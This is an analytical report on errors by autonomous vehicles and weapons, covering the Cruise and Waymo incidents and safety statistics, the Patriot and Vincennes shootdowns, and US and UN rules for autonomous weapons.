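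Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise supplied the car's logs and videos that Exponent used, and blacked out parts of the published version of Exponent's report.

The software had correctly classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them showed a possible collision. But it didn't account for what that collision might do, such as throw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had begun to brake only in the last quarter of a second and was going 18.6 mph at impact.

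Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that the taxi could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, because software that reacted to the Nissan collision would have had about two seconds to decide.

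The more unusual error came after impact, when the software misjudged where the car had been hit. It inferred the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the lidar, which detected only a raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side collision was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

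The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software didn't recognise it as a place to stop. If the software had correctly identified which side of the taxi was hit, or if the map label had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

The car paused for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. The anti-lock brakes had activated as a front wheel ran over the woman, and the traction control activated as her body resisted the car. Her legs were visible to a side camera, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven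 on without checking.

Cruise's collision software already treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a person, much as an engineer might have recommended after Tempe for unidentified objects. The woman's unstable classification therefore made no difference to what happened after impact. The software had her position wrong. Exponent found no broken sensor or computer in the Cruise car, and Uber's car hadn't reported one either.

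### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew this before the company met officials that day. In the meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole accident, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that early communications to some regulators mentioned only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

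California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. The DMV said in its order that Cruise had failed to disclose a manoeuvre that raised the risk of further injury, and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no evidence of intentional deception.

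The law firm reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it didn't interview any of the officials. Smith (2024), in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. The report is therefore most credible where it goes against those clients, as on how many employees knew. Its finding about intent calls for more caution. Cruise also faced investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Smart Cities Dive.

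Detailed logs protect the public only if regulators see them. According to Cruise, the crash was also the first in over five million miles in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian, so the mileage figures were little help in predicting it.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a school bus that had stopped for children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after finding a media report of the incident, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

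Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. Because it owns its fleet, it could change the software itself without anyone taking a car to a garage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a narrower fault than the headlines suggested. In certain circumstances, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. The cars began to respond correctly but made an error in deciding when to go.

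*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. None involved a collision. Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving while their buses were running, and the company refused.

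Waymo argued that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). But Waymo has far fewer cars there. Its cars had about two dozen violations in five months, which would come to roughly 45 in a school year, or one for every 220 by human drivers. They therefore had a lower violation rate per encounter only if they met more than one stopped bus for every 220 that human drivers met. In its statement, Waymo gave no figure for encounters in Austin, only "thousands" a week nationwide.

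On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent the company's remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. A cautious designer would want the car to stop and ask, but this safeguard failed because the agent gave the wrong answer. Human drivers also passed the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles did so, including the Waymo.

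In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). According to the agency's filing, most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software update (reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that links to the filing). The update didn't cure the problem, but the higher count doesn't necessarily mean the cars got worse, because it also depends on how long each period lasted, how many cars were on the road and how closely people were watching. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

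### Closed lanes on the freeway

A driverless taxi has an operating domain, the conditions in which the company has designed it to work and a regulator allows it to. Uber's test software would start only on routes that the company had already mapped in detail. Waymo's domain is far larger but still limited. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the DMV approved an extension to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. A robot vacuum's owner can draw a no-go zone in an app, but no regulator has to approve where the vacuum runs.

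Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways the same month. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that "the edge cases are different" there, and an engineering director noted that crashes would be more severe and that construction work could differ.

Construction zones were the main problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it drove through a zone with signs, lights and police in the distance.

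On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, while continuing tests with a person behind the wheel (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

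Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But the DMV was concerned about the workers in these zones, and a car can enter several closures without hurting anyone before it enters one where someone is standing in the lane.

The published accounts don't explain why the cars drove in. An outdated map may have contributed, because roadworks can close a lane that the stored map still shows as open, but a car is supposed to detect cones and signs as it drives. Three cars entered the same closure, which is significant because cars running the same software can repeat an error wherever the same conditions occur. Human drivers vary in habits and attention, so one driver's mistake is little help in predicting another's. Shared software also means that one good repair can fix the whole fleet.

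### How Waymo calculates its 82%

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to the company's own analysis. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes the analysis, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. For the human baseline, Waymo divides the number of injury crashes in police reports by the distance people drove in its service areas. It then adjusts the result upwards, because people don't report every minor crash, while Waymo has to report all of its own.

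Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.7 per million miles.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is 32%. If this means that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, leaving them out would reduce the human total from 1,026 to about 698, and Waymo's cars would still have had 73% fewer. An error in the adjustment could therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage but is very unlikely to remove it.

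For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Chance matters more with so few crashes. The usual 95% interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to give a separate figure for fatal crashes.

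Some differences between the two groups are harder to correct for. Waymo's cars often drive empty between trips, with no occupants who could be injured. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a sober person in a new car, but it matters less to pedestrians, who also share the road with impaired drivers and old cars.

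### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reached a similar result with older data. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same areas. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and its rate of all crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police was 68% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

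Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only 22% of 736 reports involving automated vehicles. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. If the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would double to 2.56, still 37% below the human rate.

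The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven too little for a reliable comparison. Its cars also tended to use slower streets. Half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower traffic makes injuries less likely whoever is driving, so part of the 81% may come from the choice of streets.

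Waymo also compares its cars with a simulated driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes the company's statement that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Fast, accurate perception seems to have reduced the harm. But the model put the human in the same situation, and a careful parent might have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's investigation includes how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

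### Why the average hides the strange errors

The fleet record is consistent with the freeway ban. Waymo calculated the 82% figure on city streets only, so it provides no evidence about freeways. A count of injury crashes also leaves out incidents in which a car passes a school bus or enters a work zone without hitting anybody.

Even an error that injures people could have little effect on the average injury rate. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs past a closed work zone, and that on those miles a car injures people at 1,000 times its usual rate. This would raise the overall injury rate by only 1%, or about two crashes in Waymo's 185. Nobody could detect an increase that small from the total, although road workers would have good reason to want the cars kept away.

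Incident counts can mislead when a fleet is growing. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

Strange errors stand out partly because people seldom make them. A tired driver may run a red light, but will rarely drag someone along the road because of a mislabelled lane. In December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco during a power failure that put out the traffic lights (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Most human drivers can get through a junction whose lights are out by taking turns. The same cars may be better than those drivers at noticing a cyclist at an ordinary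 junction. That situation is far more common, so it counts for much more in the average.

A regulator can act on a single kind of error before it shows up in the crash rate. The DMV's order still allowed Waymo to drive on California's city streets, where its record is strongest.

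## Military systems: investigations, tests and rules

Armed forces were using partly automatic weapons long before robot vacuums went on sale, and a few of the worst mistakes led to public inquiries. In two of these cases, radar tracked an aircraft accurately, but a computer (in 2003) or a ship's crew (in 1988) misclassified it.

### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its main job in that war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which had access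 to the jet's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other features. One class was anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent towards the airfield, its flight path met these criteria. The crew's screen then showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, which did not indicate how close the decision had been.

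The crew also tried identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a transponder on friendly aircraft answers a coded radio query, but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, rather than as missing evidence.

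The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on the specific threats from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But few people would wait if they believed a missile was heading for them, and the inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. FlightGlobal, citing a report by US Central Command, calls the operators newly trained, while the British summary calls them fully trained. Both could be true if the crew had just finished its course.

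The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it used artificial intelligence. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly jet with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the IFF can fail.

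### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Patriot batteries were involved in two more such incidents during the invasion. In one, a battery mistook an American fighter for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In the other, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy one. Defense Science Board (2005), the published summary of a classified report by a Pentagon advisory committee, reviews all three incidents and the Patriot's overall record. It calls the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

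Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one in 20,500 friendly flights. Because there were so few real missiles, those two aircraft still made up 18% of the 11 targets.

The same imbalance made the Tornado's failure to answer an IFF query weak evidence that it was a missile. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of friendly aircraft failed to answer and that enemy missiles never answered. A missing answer would then multiply the odds of a missile by 20. If friendly flights outnumbered missiles by 41,000 to 9, the odds would still be about 228 to 1 that a track that didn't answer was friendly. To make the odds even, its flight path would have to be 228 times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft. Criteria as broad as the Patriot's could hardly have provided evidence that strong. The true odds varied with the place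 and the hour, but the crew's training and screen didn't help them estimate those odds.

The IFF failures did not surprise the Defense Science Board, because the encrypted mode had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also criticised how the Patriot worked with its crew. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq was very different, a case of distribution shift. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

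### The airliner that was climbing

Giving operators more control helps only if they read the situation better than the computer does. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing some 290 people. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once and shows them on screens in a control room. Aegis recorded its data second by second, so the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered.

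| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship, nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet, just after take-off | Unidentified, assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | 40 to 30 | The transponder code the airport had assigned | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | A fighter ignoring warnings |
| 06:54 | 9 | Above 13,000 feet and climbing | A fighter descending towards the ship |

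The first error came from a single transponder reading. An operator received a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the query at the area of the airport, which military aircraft also used, and the setting didn't automatically follow the airliner. He may therefore have picked up a reply from another aircraft, possibly one on the ground. The operator never received the code again, but the contact kept its F-14 label. Only one officer in the control room questioned the label, suggesting that the contact might be a commercial flight.

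In the last minute, the officer coordinating the air picture reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown a steady climb. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the report, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they were relying on what they had heard the officer shout, their agreement added little evidence.

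The investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how the crew could contradict its own instruments. The most likely explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. The crew had plenty of reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, had received intelligence warnings for that weekend, and got no answer when they radioed the aircraft. The large screens that the captain relied on couldn't show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

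Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that it may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked and little time was left. He also wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. He still recommended better displays, including one to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. Both men were reviewing the conduct of their own forces, and the chairman put the main blame on Iran, so the tapes are better evidence than either man's opinion.

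The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a later account, puts some of the blame back on the machine. According to this account, the Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a track number. The computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept the number from the Sides, and reassigned the other number, 4474, to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

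If that is right, the crew's belief began with an accurate reading attached to the wrong aircraft. That would help explain a report that Crist found impossible to explain logically, but it doesn't excuse the adviser, who could have checked the airliner's own track. According to the account, Carlson, the captain of the Sides, also judged the contact to be an airliner from its gradual climb and its lack of a fighter's radar signals. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information.

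The ship's default label also mattered. Guidance in the region told crews to mark every track that started in Iran as unknown and assumed to be an enemy, and Crist ordered a correction afterwards. A robot vacuum that treats unknown objects as dangerous goes around them and leaves some dust, but the same rule on a warship makes the crew more likely to shoot down an unidentified airliner.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

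Air-defence crews can mistake harmless aircraft for threats. A robot meant to detect approaching people made the opposite error in a test, when it failed to detect a group of US Marines. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing the system to help a squad of soldiers notice people coming towards them in a city. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to touch it without being detected.

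All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the test to Scharre, remembered hearing them giggle the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The system had learned little beyond what a walking person looks like. A human guard would be suspicious of a box moving across open ground with giggling coming from it, even if he couldn't see who was inside. A simple motion detector might also have detected the box, much as a plain record of movement would have helped Uber's car in Tempe.

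This anecdote about training data can't support an estimate of the detection rate. Root told it from memory, and *Task & Purpose* gives no data from the test. The eight attempts weren't independent, since the Marines could copy one another's tricks, and even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a detection rate of up to 31% at the 95% confidence level. The outline is believable, because Root has no obvious reason to invent a story that makes his own agency's project look silly. Scharre told *Task & Purpose* that the test didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023, and recognition has improved greatly since the test. Training a system on boxes and fir trees would also be easy. But the Marines needed less than a day to find something missing from the system's training data, and they could look for something else the next time.

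### Cheap drones and what is known about their mistakes

In a September 2026 memo, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth argued that cheap, precise weapons built in huge numbers now threaten the expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles that armed forces have long relied on, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Many such weapons are drones that a person steers by radio. With automatic target recognition, a program on board classifies what the camera detects, so the drone can find or follow a target with less help from an operator, or none. A robot vacuum performs the same task when it tells a sock from a cable. A cheap drone is also likely to share some of the vacuum's limits, such as a small camera and a modest processor.

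Two news reports discuss the use of such weapons, but neither gives an error rate or describes a case in which a drone's recognition program chose the wrong target. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, cites activists who say drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few instances but are not yet widespread. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with autonomous functions have caused concern.

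The Pentagon makes such cases hard to find. In 2023, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on its autonomy reviews of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about them. Outsiders therefore can't learn from these reviews how often a drone mistook a tractor for a tank or how an unmanned boat classified a fishing vessel, whereas Waymo's critics have crash reports and a mileage figure to work from.

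Not every terrible strike of recent years helps fill this gap. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions the strike but doesn't report that AI chose the target. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisages future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones.

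### Is the open sea simpler than a living room?

Some battlefields are arguably easier for a machine to interpret than a home. A robot vacuum may have dozens of kinds of small object within a metre of it. An unmanned boat on the open sea has fewer kinds of object to tell apart, because most large objects on the surface are vessels. These stand out against the water on radar and move slowly enough to be tracked for many minutes. A commander can also limit a weapon to an area with no known civilian traffic.

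The number of objects matters less than how easily a system can confuse them. The sky over Kuwait was almost empty compared with a kitchen floor, and a Patriot system still mistook a jet for a missile. Even at sea, the crew of the Vincennes had to deal with gunboats, merchant ships, a patrol plane, their own helicopter and an airliner within a few minutes. Civil air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. Open ocean hundreds of miles from any port would be much simpler, but navies often fight over straits and harbours because other ships need to use them.

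Unlike a cleaning robot, a military system also faces people who are trying to fool it. Suppose a detector misses one in every hundred ways of approaching it. It catches 99% of people who choose their approach at random, but an enemy who discovers the gap can use it every time, and the detection rate falls to zero without any change in the software. As Scharre told *Task & Purpose*, people will always be able to evolve. Tests with randomly chosen targets can't measure this weakness, so letting the Marines cheat was a better test than a seventh day of walking would have been.

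Deception also makes false alarms more likely, because people who expect it have less reason to trust signs that somebody is harmless. In the Department of Defense inquiry, the chairman noted that although Flight 655 was inside a civil air corridor, an attacker would probably prefer to fly in one if it confused his target. The airliner's civilian-style transponder code also proved little, since an attacker could use one as camouflage. A message attached to the inquiry has the subject line "Iranian aircraft mimics U.S. IFF squawks" (a squawk is a transponder's reply).

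### The American directive and its tests

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and updated in January 2023. The text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers the whole life of a weapon, from design and testing to use, and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but they must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That judgment can be brief, as it was for the Patriot crew in the Tornado case, who exercised it for about a minute. The people who approve each weapon decide what level is appropriate.

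The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), says the department requires extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before it approves a weapon. According to a description quoted by DefenseScoop, the procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within set geographical limits and can be stopped. These demands are sensible, and the geographical limit resembles a driverless taxi's operating domain. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

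Testing whether a weapon works as intended might not have prevented either shootdown. Aegis worked as designed, and the Patriot applied its criteria as programmed. Finding the fault in the Patriot's criteria would have taken a great many test flights by friendly aircraft, some with broken transponders. To show with 95% confidence that a battery would fire on fewer than one friendly flight in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 such flights without a mistaken shot. Only a simulation could provide that many, and it would include silent transponders only if somebody had thought to include them.

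On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast. But the memorandum also requires the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and DefenseScoop notes that it reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements.

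### "Develop", not "negotiate"

Early on 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for lethal autonomous weapons. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

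About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, Khaama Press reports. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening formal negotiations and failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down. A mandate to write a text is real progress after 13 years of talks, but it doesn't prevent any weapon from being built or used in the meantime.

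The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The word "unpredictable" will need a careful definition, because a ban on only those weapons whose behaviour nobody could predict might miss weapons whose behaviour people could have predicted but didn't. Engineers could have read the Patriot's criteria and predicted that a jet on the Tornado's path, with a dead transponder, would meet them, but nobody did so in time. A trained recognition model is harder to predict even in principle, because it has no list of criteria to read.

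### A command for autonomous warfare

While diplomats argued over wording, the Pentagon was setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command to get autonomous weapons into use. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule in an internal memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned weapons quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

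Military Times reports that the Army wants to buy and field several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including combat vehicles, artillery and supply boats. The Army also plans to add drone and robotics specialists to its units. This could help with one problem from 2003, because specialists have more time to learn how a system fails.

The command is not certain to be established. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the broad buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the annual defence bill as shaky.

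It is still undecided who will test the weapons. Hegseth's plan calls for a new way of buying weapons that brings soldiers and manufacturers together and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate committee's version of the defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, which check whether a weapon works in soldiers' hands. Testing close to the users could reveal a bad display or an overly broad criterion sooner than testing in a distant laboratory. But the organisation that decides whether a weapon has passed would also have a deadline for fielding it.

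## Whether small failures say anything about large ones

A robot vacuum that spreads dog waste and a missile battery that shoots down a friendly jet have both acted on wrong information about their surroundings. One might infer that engineers who can't prevent the first mistake won't prevent the second. *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, reasons in roughly this way. It starts with a fly genetics textbook whose Amazon price passed $23.6 million in April 2011. One bookseller's program always charged 1.27059 times its rival's price, and the rival's program always charged 0.9983 times the first one's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The essay discusses this alongside near-catastrophes and argues that autonomous weapons could start a war unexpectedly.

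An absurd book price does little harm. The example is evidence about weapons only to the extent that the booksellers' pricing systems and weapons are alike in relevant ways.

### What cheap and costly machines share

Some failures have the same cause in household robots and larger autonomous systems. Laser light passes through clear glass whether the sensor is on a vacuum or a car, and the kind of neural network that Hein and colleagues studied can make wrong predictions with high confidence in either.

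But two failures can both be misperceptions and still have different mechanisms. Jesse Newton's Roomba almost certainly never registered the waste, while Uber's test car registered the woman it killed for more than five seconds but kept discarding her earlier positions. A better sensor might have saved Newton's rug, but it would probably have done little to prevent the crash in Tempe.

Cheap robots also get far more use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some odd situation comes up once in ten million runs. Vacuums that together make ten million runs a day will encounter it about once a day, while a fleet of 1,000 costly machines, each used once a day, will encounter it about once in 27 years. The vacuums could therefore expose a problem decades early, if somebody notices the harm and tells the maker. This works only for situations that both kinds of machine can encounter, so vacuums would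 not expose a problem with reading radar tracks.

Another argument is that organisations repeat their mistakes. iRobot, for example, knew of many dog-waste messes before it could announce a solution. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes two similar false alarms in the American military, which had every reason to be careful. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer led officers to believe that a Soviet attack was under way, and less than a year later a faulty chip caused a similar false alarm. But other weapons programmes are a better guide than a vacuum maker to how a weapons programme handles its known faults.

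### The same error in three weapons

In his report, Scharre compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for each target. He treats risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences. He assesses the consequences using "damage potential", the harm a system could do before somebody corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the task and the place are, and on how long the failure can continue.

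He illustrates this with weapons that attack enemy radars and could all use the same sensor and recognition program. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a flying munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target because it destroys itself on impact. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to attack could keep firing until it ran out. If the program mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one, all three weapons would make the same error, but the damage would depend on flight time, ammunition and whether anyone could intervene.

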